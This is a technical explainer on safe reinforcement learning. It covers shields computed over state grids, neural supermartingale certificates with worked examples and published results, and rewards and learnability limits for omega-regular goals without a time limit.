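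The computation starts with all cells that contain no dead state. It deletes each cell where every action can lead outside the current set. Deleting a cell may remove another cell's last safe action, so this step repeats until a pass deletes nothing. The result is the largest safe set. If the player can stay safe forever from a cell, some action there leads only to other such cells, so no pass deletes it.

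A miniature version shows a deletion. Suppose the grid records only the peak height of each bounce, and the player decides once per bounce whether to hit the ball as it passes 4 metres on the way up. A ball on its way to a peak of 5 metres passes that point at 4.43 metres per second. The weakest hit sends it down at 0.9 × 4.43 + 4 = 7.99 metres per second, as if it had fallen from 7.25 metres. The worst bounce keeps 85 per cent of the speed and therefore 72 per cent of the height, so the next peak is at least 5.24 metres. The same arithmetic gives the other entries:

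| Peak (metres) | Next peak after waiting | Next peak after a hit | First pass | Allowed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | lower | no hit possible | outside from the start | – |
| 4 to 5 | 2.9 to 4.7 | 3.5 to 7.2 | deleted | – |
| 5 to 6 | 3.6 to 5.6 | 5.2 to 8.8 | stays | hit |
| 6 to 7 | 4.3 to 6.6 | 6.3 to 10.3 | stays | hit |
| 7 or more | 5.1 or more | 7.3 or more | stays | hit or wait |

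The lowest cell contains dead states, so it is never in the set. The first pass deletes the cell from 4 to 5, because both actions can drop the ball below 4. In the second pass, waiting becomes unsafe in the cell from 6 to 7, since the next peak could be 4.3, which is in the deleted cell. Hitting from the 6 to 7 cell is still safe, so it stays in the set and the computation stops. The resulting shield forces a hit below 7 metres and lets the learner choose above that height.

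The deleted cell also shows that a coarse grid can rule out safe states. Hitting the ball at every bounce would keep it bouncing forever if it peaks at 4.6 metres, but might not if it peaks at 4.1 metres, and both heights fall in the same cell.

The shield guarantees safety with no time limit, although no learner can guarantee "always safe" after a number of samples fixed in advance. The shield can do this because it is computed from a list of what is possible, so it does not have to discover rare events. It also needs the randomness to be bounded. The heater's normally distributed noise can push the temperature out of range from any starting point, so the same computation would delete every cell for that room.

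### What the sample points can miss

Computing the exact list of landing cells is hard. An algorithm exists for the ball but may take doubly exponential time, and for some systems with trigonometric functions the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the ball from evenly spaced points in each cell, assume the worst bounce, and record where it lands. They tested each shield with an agent that acted at random for up to a million episodes, because a trained agent might behave too well to challenge the shield.

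| Cell width | Cells | Points per cell | Time | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 | 1 min 50 s | found |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 16 | 2 min 14 s | none |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 256 | 11 min 3 s | none |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 4 | 16 min 49 s | none |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 16 | 19 min | none |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 256 | 56 min 32 s | none |

A million runs without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about five in a million. The paper gives a limit of one in a million for the ball, which is lower than a million runs can support. Its limit of five in a million for the other systems is correct.

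If the samples miss a landing cell, the shield may allow an action that can kill the ball. In a separate check on 100 million random states, three points per dimension predicted more than 99 per cent of landings. An episode has 1,200 decisions, so a 1 per cent error rate would mean about 12 missed landings per episode. Most would probably be harmless, because a missed cell tends to be next to one that the samples found and just as safe. But the check cannot rule out a dangerous exception, and a learner trained to use few hits has an incentive to stay close to the edge of the safe set.

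An over-approximation may list too many landing cells but never too few, so a shield built from it is safe whenever the model is correct. Brorholt and colleagues computed such a shield with JuliaReach, a program that encloses all reachable states. This shield largely agreed with the sampled one and was slightly more cautious, but it took 41 hours to compute, about 130 times as long as the 16-point method on the same grid. With time steps twice as long, the computation took more than 24 hours and classified the starting state as unsafe.

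Sampling has since become faster and more automatic. The tool in *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) built a ball shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds, then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 rectangles. Choosing better coordinates reduces the computation far more. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) replaces the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant in flight. The peak height in the miniature grid is the same quantity in other units. With energy and velocity as coordinates, the tool needed 1,300 cells and five seconds.

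The tool is more convenient than the earlier method, but it samples random outcomes from the simulator instead of assuming the worst case, so it can miss rare outcomes unless the user raises the number of repetitions. The user must also decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. Leaving the grid is harmless for a ball that flies too high, but if a system is dangerous outside the grid, counting that region as safe would make the shield worthless.

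### During training or afterwards

Engineers can use a shield from the start of training, or train without one and add it when they install the controller. In the 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues compared both options with unshielded agents that received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. Larger penalties made the unshielded agents safer but did not guarantee safety. One policy trained with the penalty of 1,000 used about 48 hits per run and could still let the ball stop bouncing.

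Agents trained under the shield did better than agents given it after training. The paper shows the ball's costs only in a chart, but it gives figures for a car that has to follow another closely without crashing. With the shield added after training, the average cost was 11,371 when the shield intervened by picking a safe action at random, and 10,768 when its picks were optimised for cost. The agent trained under the shield averaged 6,912. Training under the shield teaches an agent to plan without the forbidden actions, so the shield doesn't later override actions its plans depend on.

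Under its shield, the 2025 tool learned a policy for the ball that used about 35 hits in 120 seconds, with no unsafe run in 10,000. An agent trained without the shield, and only to minimize hits, never hit the ball, and all 10,000 of its runs were unsafe.

### Formulas in place of cells

A grid has to stop somewhere, whereas a formula such as "x < 10" covers infinitely many states at once. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from specifications in which LTL's "always" and "next" connect statements about numbers. In their example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y. Two rules always apply:

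- if x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step;
- if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step.

The method groups values of x by which combinations of "x < 10", "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" the agent can still bring about. All values up to 8 leave the same combinations open, x = 9 leaves fewer, and all values from 10 upwards form a third group. This reduces the infinitely many inputs to three, and a standard program can solve the resulting finite game. While the system runs, a solver finds a value of y that satisfies the chosen combination. For example, suppose x was 5 and is now 10, and the agent proposes 11. The shield replaces 11 with 10 because y must be above 9 and at most 10. Computing such a replacement took about 0.16 milliseconds on average over 13 test specifications.

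A specification is realizable if the agent can always answer in a way that satisfies it, whatever the environment does. The example is realizable because the answer 10 always works. If the first rule required y > 10, the specification would be unrealizable, because an x of 5 followed by an x of 10 would leave no legal answer. A shield for that specification could run for a long time before this sequence occurred and caused it to fail.

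Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check before a robot is switched on whether it will have a safe action in every situation. Their robot crosses an unknown area with 23 distance sensors and chooses its speed and turning angle from continuous ranges. One group of rules limits turns and movements near obstacles. Another forbids the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place, so that it does not oscillate in front of a wall. When the memory of recent actions is long and the actions are divided coarsely, this second group can leave no safe action. In one such configuration, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 episodes. Another configuration never ran out in 500 episodes, but the check proved that situations without a safe action exist.

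With a realizable configuration, Kim and colleagues tested several agents in 500 runs each. A well-trained agent collided in 3 per cent of runs without a shield and in none with the collision rules, and its success rate stayed at 87 per cent. When they cut off an agent's sensor data, it collided in 78 per cent of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero, but the agent reached its target in only 40 per cent of runs, and in the rest it mostly oscillated until time ran out. The rule against repetition, together with a solver that picks the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, raised success to 69 per cent.

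About 1 per cent of those last runs ended in a collision, even though the specification was realizable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the robot's incomplete view and expect more sensors to prevent it. The proof covers only what the sensors read, and they can miss an obstacle that fits between two beams.

Realizability is undecidable in general if a formula can refer freely to earlier values of its variables. Kim and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the current state and action determine the next values that matter for safety. Their check may still reject a usable shield because it also covers states that a shielded robot would never reach. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) deals with specifications that fail the check.

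### The model that the learner was supposed to do without

Unlike Q-learning, all these shields need a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* identifies this as the main downside of shielding, since somebody must supply at least an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when.

The shield needs less than a full model. It can ignore rewards, exact probabilities and any variable that doesn't affect safety, such as the number of hits so far. A simulator is enough for the sampling method, and the heater's learner also trained in one. But the parts of the model that the shield does use must be correct. Suppose the real ball can lose 20 per cent of its speed in a bounce, but the model allows for only 15. With the model's limit, a peak of 5 metres is safe in the miniature grid. With the larger loss, three bad bounces in a row lower the peak to 4.6, 4.2 and then 3.7 metres,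 and the ball is lost even though the player hits it every time.

Some recent shields learn part of the model. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume a finite MDP whose possible transitions are known but whose transition probabilities are not. They estimate the probabilities during training and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. The shield limits risk over a fixed number of steps to a chosen level. If the limit is 20 per cent and an action's risk is estimated from the data so far at between 10 and 30 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action, and the learner may then never collect the data needed to show that the risk is within the limit. An optimistic shield allows the action, even though the true risk may be as high as 30 per cent. The shield also does not count risk that the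 agent has already taken, so the total over a long run can exceed the limit.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) extends approximate shields to continuous states and actions and gives probabilistic safety guarantees. None of these methods ensures safety from the first step of training without prior knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing about an action can find out whether it is dangerous only by trying it.

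## Proving that a trained neural controller is safe

A neural network can learn to steer a car with seven state variables, but a grid over seven variables has too many cells to check, and simulated drives give only a statistical bound on how often the car fails. Another way to prove properties of such a policy is to find a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a few inequalities, each involving at most one step of the system. If the inequalities hold, the policy meets its specification with at least a stated probability, however long the run lasts.

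### Four conditions on one function

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, study systems in which the next state depends on the present state, the action and random noise. Their specification is "reach-avoid": from every initial state, the run must enter a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. There is no deadline. A function V is a certificate for this specification if it meets four conditions:

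- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) on every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least ε, where ε is a fixed positive number.

Žikelić and colleagues call such a function a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

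To see why the conditions are enough, we follow V along a run and stop as soon as the run enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Every step before that lowers the expected value of V by at least ε. Since V starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so the run stops with probability 1.

The expected value of V when the run stops is still at most 1, because V never rises on average. Let q be the probability that the run stops because V reached 1/(1 − p). Those runs contribute at least q/(1 − p) to the expected value, so q/(1 − p) ≤ 1 and therefore q ≤ 1 − p. All other runs stop in the target, and they never enter an unsafe state because V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every such state. The run therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

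This argument does not depend on the number of steps, unlike the error bound for the heater's grid. If V falls on average from every state, it also falls on average from whichever state the run reaches next.

### A certificate worked out by hand

Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x + u + w, and the policy chooses u = −x/2. The noise w is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Under this policy the system follows

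x′ = 0.5x + w

The run starts somewhere between −1 and 1. The target is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and every state at a distance of 3 or more from zero is unsafe. Take V = x². The average of w is 0 and the average of w² is 0.01, so the expected next value of V is 0.25x² + 0.01. The expected fall is therefore

x² − (0.25x² + 0.01) = 0.75x² − 0.01

Outside the target, x² exceeds 0.04, so the fall is at least 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. V is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 9 on the unsafe ones. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 9 gives p = 8/9 ≈ 0.889, so the policy reaches the target safely with at least that probability.

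The true probability is 1. A run that starts within 1 of zero is within 0.6 of zero after one step and stays there. From any such state outside the target, the noise pushes the run toward zero half the time, and each such push takes it into the target in one step. A run therefore needs at most three steps on average, whereas the certificate only shows that it needs at most 1/0.02 = 50 on average.

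The certificate understates the probability because the argument uses only the noise's effect on the average of V. Another system with the same averages could satisfy the same four conditions and fail much more often than this harmless one. For example, if V jumped from 1 to 9 with a probability just below 1/9 and otherwise dropped to 0, the system would fail in almost one run out of nine.

Choosing V = x⁴ instead raises p to 80/81, or about 98.8 per cent, because V is then at least 81 on the unsafe states. The smallest expected fall outside the target is 0.0008, which is still positive. Every higher even power also works, and x¹⁴ gives a certified probability of more than 99.9999 per cent. No V gives p = 1, because V would have to be infinite on the unsafe states. Žikelić and colleagues exclude that case unless there are no unsafe states.

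Because the proof ignores most of what is known about the noise, it also works for other noise distributions. If w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of w² is still 0.01, so V = x² still gives the bound of 8/9. A shield would reject every state, as it would for the heater, because normal noise can, very rarely, push x past 3 from any starting point.

The guarantee ends when the run enters the target. For safety that lasts forever, the target has to be empty and ε has to be 0, since V cannot fall by a fixed amount forever without becoming negative. With these changes, V is a stochastic barrier function, an older kind of certificate. In the example with noise of ±0.1, the larger of x² and 1 is such a function. It never rises on average, so it proves that the run stays safe forever with probability at least 8/9. With normal noise it correctly fails, because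 a large enough disturbance eventually makes the run unsafe.

### Training the certificate along with the policy

V is too hard to guess for a pendulum controlled by a neural network, so Žikelić and colleagues represent it with a second network. They find this network by alternating between two programs, a learner and a verifier.

The method first trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then adjusts both networks to reduce a loss that adds up how far V violates the conditions at sample states. It estimates the expected next value of V by averaging over a few random noise values. This estimate can be inaccurate without invalidating the proof, which does not depend on the learner.

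The verifier has to establish the conditions at infinitely many states. It places a mesh of points over the state space, so that every state is within a distance τ of some point, and at each point outside the target it checks a stricter condition:

expected next V < present V − τ · K, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the system and the policy. Moving from a mesh point to a nearby state changes V by at most τ · L_V, the action by at most τ · L_π, and the next state by at most τ · L_f · (L_π + 1). The margin τ · K accounts for these changes, so a condition that holds at the mesh points with this margin holds everywhere between them.

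In the example, the system x + u + w has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the policy −x/2 has one of 0.5. The slope of V = x² is at most 6 between −3 and 3, so K = 6 × 2.5 = 15. The margin Kτ must be smaller than the smallest expected fall, which is 0.02, so τ must be below about 0.0013, and the check needs roughly 2,300 points. Near the edge of the target, where the expected fall is smallest, the fall changes by only 0.3 per unit of x. The margin is fifty times larger than it needs to be there because K has to cover the steepest part of V, which is at the other end of the range.

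There is no formula for the average output of a neural network, so the verifier bounds the expected value at each mesh point from above. It divides the possible noise values into small cells, bounds the largest value that V can take for each cell, and weights these bounds by the cells' probabilities. It computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. It also uses interval arithmetic to check that V is low enough on the initial states and high enough on the unsafe ones.

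If every check succeeds, the guarantee holds for the policy. If not, the verifier sends the points where a condition failed to the learner, which adds them to its samples and retrains both networks. The next round of checks uses a finer mesh. The loop continues until every check succeeds or time runs out.

### Results in two dimensions

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with two state variables. For comparison, they derived a safety bound from an earlier kind of certificate that proves only that the system reaches the target.

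| Task | Safety bound worked out afterwards | Reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none found | 90.4% |

These are the highest probabilities the method certified within a three-hour limit. The paper does not give a run time for each task.

The tasks are small, and the first, the linear system, is also easy. Its first variable starts between 0.2 and 0.25 from zero, on either side, and the target extends to 0.2. According to the printed equations, a constant input of −0.2 if the variable starts positive, or 0.2 if it starts negative, takes every initial state into the target in one step, whatever the noise. The missing 6.7 per cent therefore probably comes from a loose certificate rather than a real risk of failure.

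In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with inadequate policies, cutting the initial training from 100 rounds to 20, and tried to certify them. With the policy held fixed, the search failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, it certified 96.7 per cent for the linear system after four rounds of the loop and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance after three, but still failed on the pendulum. The loop therefore usually certifies a revised policy, and the problem is harder for an engineer who has to keep the original network unchanged.

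### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

To prove a probability of 99.9999 per cent, V has to be at least a million on the unsafe states. In the hand-worked example, V would have to rise from 1 at x = 1 to a million at x = 3, so its slope would have to be at least about 500,000 somewhere. A steep V has a large K, which requires a very fine mesh.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, which requires a slope of 6.9. The exponential of the network's output is an ordinary certificate, so the proof above still applies.

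The gain comes from measuring the margin as a percentage. Suppose K is 20 for the logarithm, τ is 0.001 and the required probability is 99.99 per cent. The logarithm can then change by up to 0.02 between a mesh point and its neighbours, so V can change by about 2 per cent. Where V is 148, the check needs a margin of about 3. Without the logarithm, the margin everywhere would have to be large enough for the steepest region, where V is near 10,000 and 2 per cent is 200. V would then need an expected fall of 200 even from a state where it is only 148, which is impossible. Badings and colleagues calculate that the mesh would have to be more than 60 times finer in each dimension to make up for this.

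Their second improvement is a better estimate of the Lipschitz constants. Computing the exact constant of a large network is intractable, so the verifier has to use an upper bound. The usual method multiplies the bounds for each layer, as if the most sensitive part of every layer fed the most sensitive part of the next. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by how much it affects later layers. They also use the fact that a common type of neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, computes the average of its input and its input's absolute value. For a small network in the paper, the usual bound is 10, the weights reduce it to 6, and both ideas together reduce it to 4. This is the network's exact constant, since its output has a slope of 4 wherever only the first hidden neuron is active.

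The verifier also refines the mesh only where this could help. If V fails to fall at a mesh point even without the margin, a finer mesh can't fix this, so the verifier passes the point to the learner as a counterexample.

The next table compares the full method with a re-implementation of the 2022 conditions. Both ran on the same computer, which had a fast graphics card. Times are averages over ten random seeds. Except for the drone, a method counts as failing if at least three of its ten runs take longer than 30 minutes.

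| Task | State variables | 2022 conditions: best result | Logarithmic method: best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Linear system, obstacles in the way | 2 | fails at 80% | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | fails at 90% | 99.9999% in 454 s |
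| Planar robot | 3 | fails at 80% | 99.99% in 400 s |
| Drone | 4 | – | 99.99% within 90 minutes, 5 of 10 runs |

Some of the re-implementation's figures are lower than those of Žikelić and colleagues, who allowed three hours and reported the best result. The fourth row is the most persuasive two-dimensional result, because the policy has to steer around unsafe blocks between the start and the target.

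With the logarithmic method, proving a higher probability takes little extra time. The pendulum takes 77 seconds at 80 per cent and 137 at 99.9999 per cent. Adding variables increases the computation much more. The initial mesh for the drone has about 1.3 million cells with τ set to 0.06, and would have 1.6 billion with τ at 0.01, the value used for the two-dimensional tasks. The seven-variable car is far outside this range.

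Badings and colleagues also started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms. The loop could usually certify a revised version at 99.9999 per cent, although no single choice of settings worked for every task. Longer training tended to slow certification slightly, perhaps because it had tuned the policies too closely to the reward.

### Goals that never end

A thermostat or a patrol robot runs indefinitely, so reaching a target once is not enough. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends certificates to omega-regular specifications, which cover infinite runs and include all of LTL. The paper breaks each specification into Streett pairs, which are pairs of sets (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often.

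The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount in the part of A outside B, may rise by a limited amount in B, and never rises on average anywhere else. If a run visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often, the function would have to keep falling after the last visit to B and would end up below zero. A run therefore satisfies the pair with probability 1.

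The function x² from the hand-worked example also works for this property. Here A contains all states and B is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The function falls by at least 0.02 outside B and rises by at most 0.01 inside it, so the run returns to B infinitely often. The same holds for normal noise, even though the run then also passes 3 infinitely often. The certificate only proves that the run returns to B, so proving that it avoids the unsafe states would need a separate pair.

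Abate, Giacobbe and Roy find these functions by fixing a template, such as all polynomials of degree 2, and having a solver choose the coefficients. In one call, the solver finds the certificate, the policy and a set that the run never leaves. The method works if the expected next value can be written as a polynomial, which is true of the example but not of most neural networks.

Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many algorithms estimate a policy's value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward to every step the run spends in B, or in a region from which it will never visit A or B again. The value rises as the run gets closer to a reward, so subtracting it from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls. The paper proves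 that this function is a valid certificate if the policy satisfies the pair with probability 1 and the expected time to the next reward, starting from any state in A outside B, never exceeds some bound H. A second reward design requires only the specification. Both results cover continuous state spaces.

The experiments cover only a finite grid world, in which the researchers computed the value function exactly by solving the Bellman equations. A learned value function would have errors, and the certificate tolerates only small ones. The proof guarantees a fall of (1 − γ) · γ^(H − 1) per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 50 this is about 0.006, while the values can be as large as 100. An error of about 0.003 in the value of each state could cancel the fall. The theorem also assumes that the policy satisfies the specification, which is what an engineer wants to prove, so somebody still has to check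 the function afterwards.

### What somebody has to know about the system

Unlike Q-learning, the verifier of Žikelić and colleagues needs the function f that describes the system, a Lipschitz constant for f, and the probability distribution of the noise. The state space must be bounded so that a finite mesh can cover it. The noise must also be bounded, or consist of independent components with known distributions. Even a million recorded steps from a real machine would not establish any of this with certainty.

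If the model is wrong, the guarantee may no longer hold, but a certificate with more margin tolerates larger errors. In the hand-worked example, x² remains a certificate as long as the average of w² is below 0.03, which allows noise of up to ±0.17 instead of ±0.1. It also remains valid if the control input has only 30 per cent of its assumed effect. With noise of ±0.2 the check fails, although the policy still reaches the target safely every time.

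A network trained until it only just passes the check may leave a much smaller margin for error. Badings and colleagues list robustness to changes in the system as future work. Two titles from 2026 concern systems that are not completely fixed in advance. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* covers models in which parameters replace some of the numbers, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* covers checking certificates while the system runs.

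### When the search finds nothing

The algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" if it runs out of time. The policy may be unsafe, the learner may have missed a certificate that exists, or the mesh may have been too coarse to confirm the one the learner found. A counterexample from the verifier shows that a particular V is wrong, but doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe.

An exhaustive search through one class of functions can fail even when the policy is safe. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the policy in the hand-worked example succeeds with at least 95 per cent probability, and searches only quadratic functions. V would have to be at most 1 at distance 1 from zero and at least 20 at distance 3, but a non-negative quadratic that meets the first condition cannot exceed 9 at both 3 and −3. The solver of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy is complete for a given template, so it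 would correctly report that no quadratic works. Yet the policy always succeeds, and V(x) = x⁴ proves a success probability of at least 98.8 per cent.

A policy can reach its target with a given probability even when no certificate for that probability exists. A fair random walk on the whole numbers, which goes up or down by one with equal probability, reaches zero with probability 1 from any starting point, but its average time to get there is infinite. If zero is the target and no state is unsafe, a certificate V for probability 1 would have to fall by a fixed amount on average from every state except zero. That would make the average time finite, so no such certificate exists. Certificates do exist for any lower probability p, because V then only has to fall at states where it is at most 1/(1 − p).

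Showing that a policy is unsafe requires evidence of failures, and simulation is often the quickest way to get it. If 200 of 1,000 independent runs enter the unsafe set before reaching the target, the true failure rate is almost certainly above 15 per cent, which rules out a 90 per cent certificate. If none of the 1,000 runs fails but the search still finds no certificate, the policy may well be good, and the engineer can try a larger network, a finer mesh or a lower probability.

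## Goals with no time limit on a cart-pole and a boat

A certificate can prove that a policy meets a goal with no deadline, but checking it requires the system's equations. A model-free learner observes only finite stretches of behaviour, whereas "keep the pole upright forever" describes an infinite run. Limiting the task to a fixed number of steps, as in the heater example, avoids the problem. Without a limit, the learner needs a reward whose best policy is also the best policy for the endless goal. Such rewards exist for finite MDPs, but they contain a parameter that can't be chosen safely without some knowledge of the system, and with infinitely many states a correct value may not exist.

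### Automata that read infinite runs

An omega-regular specification is one that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs. A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting transitions, and it accepts a run if at least one of them occurs infinitely often. It uses this rule because an infinite run has no final state to check. For the goal "visit the charging point again and again", the accepting transitions are the steps at which the robot is at the charging point.

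Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular goal. Suppose one accepted exactly the runs in which a robot eventually stays in its dock forever. Whenever the robot stayed in the dock long enough, the automaton would have to take an accepting transition. The robot could then leave, return, wait for the next accepting transition, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this run even though the robot leaves the dock infinitely often.

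A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this with a guess. Its first part has no accepting transitions, and its second part is deterministic. For the dock, the automaton stays in the first part until it guesses that the robot will remain in the dock forever, then jumps to the second. The second part accepts as long as the robot stays in the dock and permanently rejects the run if the robot leaves. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action, so the learner chooses when to make it.

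If an automaton had to guess the next toss of a coin, the learner would guess wrong half the time, and the product would understate the true probability of satisfaction. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* therefore uses automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that the highest probability of satisfaction is always the same on the product as on the original MDP. Every omega-regular goal has such an automaton, and suitable limit-deterministic automata are often used.

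### A reward that ends the run

Sadigh and colleagues (2014) made the first attempt to learn such goals without a model. They used Rabin automata, which have pairs of sets of transitions, one set bad and the other good. A run is accepted if, for some pair, it takes the bad transitions only finitely often and the good ones infinitely often. They penalized the learner for the bad transitions of one pair and rewarded it for the good ones. Hahn and colleagues showed that this method may miss the best policy. It can fail, for example, if chance sends half of the runs into a region where only the second pair can be satisfied, because rewards based on the first pair don't favor policies that satisfy the second.

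Hahn and colleagues use a Büchi automaton instead. Each time a run takes an accepting transition, it has a small probability λ of ending with a reward of 1. There are no other rewards. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually receives the reward with probability 1, while a run with only n of them receives it with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The expected reward is therefore the probability of satisfying the goal, plus an overestimate from runs that take some accepting transitions but only finitely many.

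This corrects the earlier example in which average reward favoured the wrong policy. The reliable policy now earns 1, and the one that fails on half its runs earns 0.5.

The overpayment can still mislead the learner if λ is too large. Suppose a factory has to choose between two machines, and the goal is for parts to keep coming out forever. Machine A fails to start with probability 0.1 and otherwise delivers a part at every step forever. Machine B always starts and also delivers a part at every step, but after each part it breaks down for good with probability 0.001. A meets the goal with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0. The expected reward for A is 0.9 whatever λ is. For B, it is the probability that the run ends with a payment before the machine breaks down:

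λ / (λ + 0.001 · (1 − λ))

With λ = 0.01, this is 0.910, so the learner chooses B, which is certain to break down. With λ = 0.001, it is 0.500, and the learner chooses A. The switch happens at λ ≈ 0.0089. If B broke down with probability one in a million, λ would have to be below about 0.000009 for the learner to choose A.

A small enough λ exists for every finite MDP, because the only policies on the product that matter are the finitely many that pick one fixed action in each state. Let g be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best of these and the next best, and let K bound the expected number of accepting transitions on failing runs. The expected reward exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most λK, so any λ below g/K gives the right policy. But g and K depend on the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner does not know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning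 Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) makes the same point about this whole family of rewards, whose best policy is guaranteed to be best for the LTL goal only in a limit that no actual parameter setting reaches.

Choosing a tiny λ to be safe slows learning. With λ = 0.001, a successful run takes 1,000 accepting transitions on average before the learner gets any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a reward equivalent to a "biased" discount. One such scheme gives a reward of λ immediately at every accepting transition and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − λ, with no discount at other steps. After n accepting transitions the total is again 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The learner gets its first reward much sooner, but the right λ is still unknown.

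### What a finite sample cannot show

Machine B also looks good in tests. It survives 100 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, but it survives forever with probability 0. Longer tests would reveal the problem, though a machine that breaks down once in a billion steps would still pass them.

Yang and colleagues prove that only LTL goals with a fixed horizon are PAC-learnable, using pairs of MDPs that look the same to the learner until a rare transition occurs. In the simplest pair, the learner starts in state g and has to reach state h. It has two actions, and both usually keep it in g. One leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. The two MDPs differ only in which action is which.

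If p is one in a million, 100,000 samples contain no departure from g with probability about 0.905. The learner then cannot tell which MDP it is in. No policy is close to optimal in both, so in at least one of them the learner returns a bad policy at least half the time when it sees no departure. Its failure probability there is at least 0.45. The same bound holds for any larger sample if p is small enough.

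The result holds even if the learner has a simulator and can sample any action in any state. But it concerns only sample sizes fixed in advance for all MDPs of a given size, so it does not rule out convergence in the limit or show that any particular machine is hard to learn.

Yang and colleagues list four ways around it. Engineers can restrict themselves to goals with a fixed horizon, accept a confidence interval that may be uninformative, assume something about the environment, or change the goal. Using the reward of Hahn and colleagues with a fixed λ changes the goal, so the learner solves a slightly different problem, whose solution may not be the one the engineer wanted.

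### How long a run has to be

Perez and colleagues give their learner an extra number, the ε-recurrence time. A fixed policy turns a finite MDP into a Markov chain, and every run of the chain eventually enters a closed set, which is a set of states that the run never leaves and within which it can get from any state to any other. The states in this set determine whether the run satisfies the goal. The ε-recurrence time of the chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such time over all policies that pick one fixed action in each state.

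For machine B, the only closed set is the broken state. With ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 steps, because the machine has broken down in 95 per cent of runs by then.

If T is known, the learner can estimate a Markov chain's success probability by sampling runs of length T, drawing a graph of the transitions in each run, and checking whether the closed set in that graph meets the goal. On average, at most a fraction ε of runs are misleading. With ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the estimate is within 2ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. For machine B with ε = δ = 0.05, 738 runs, or about 2.2 million steps, give an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with probability at least 95%.

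To choose between actions, Perez and colleagues' algorithm builds a model of the MDP and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until an action has been tried k times in a state, the model treats it as leading straight to success, so the best policy in the model tends to lead to rarely tried actions. The algorithm follows this policy for T steps from the start, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the policy cannot reach an action tried fewer than k times within T steps. With high probability, the policy is then within 6ε of optimal.

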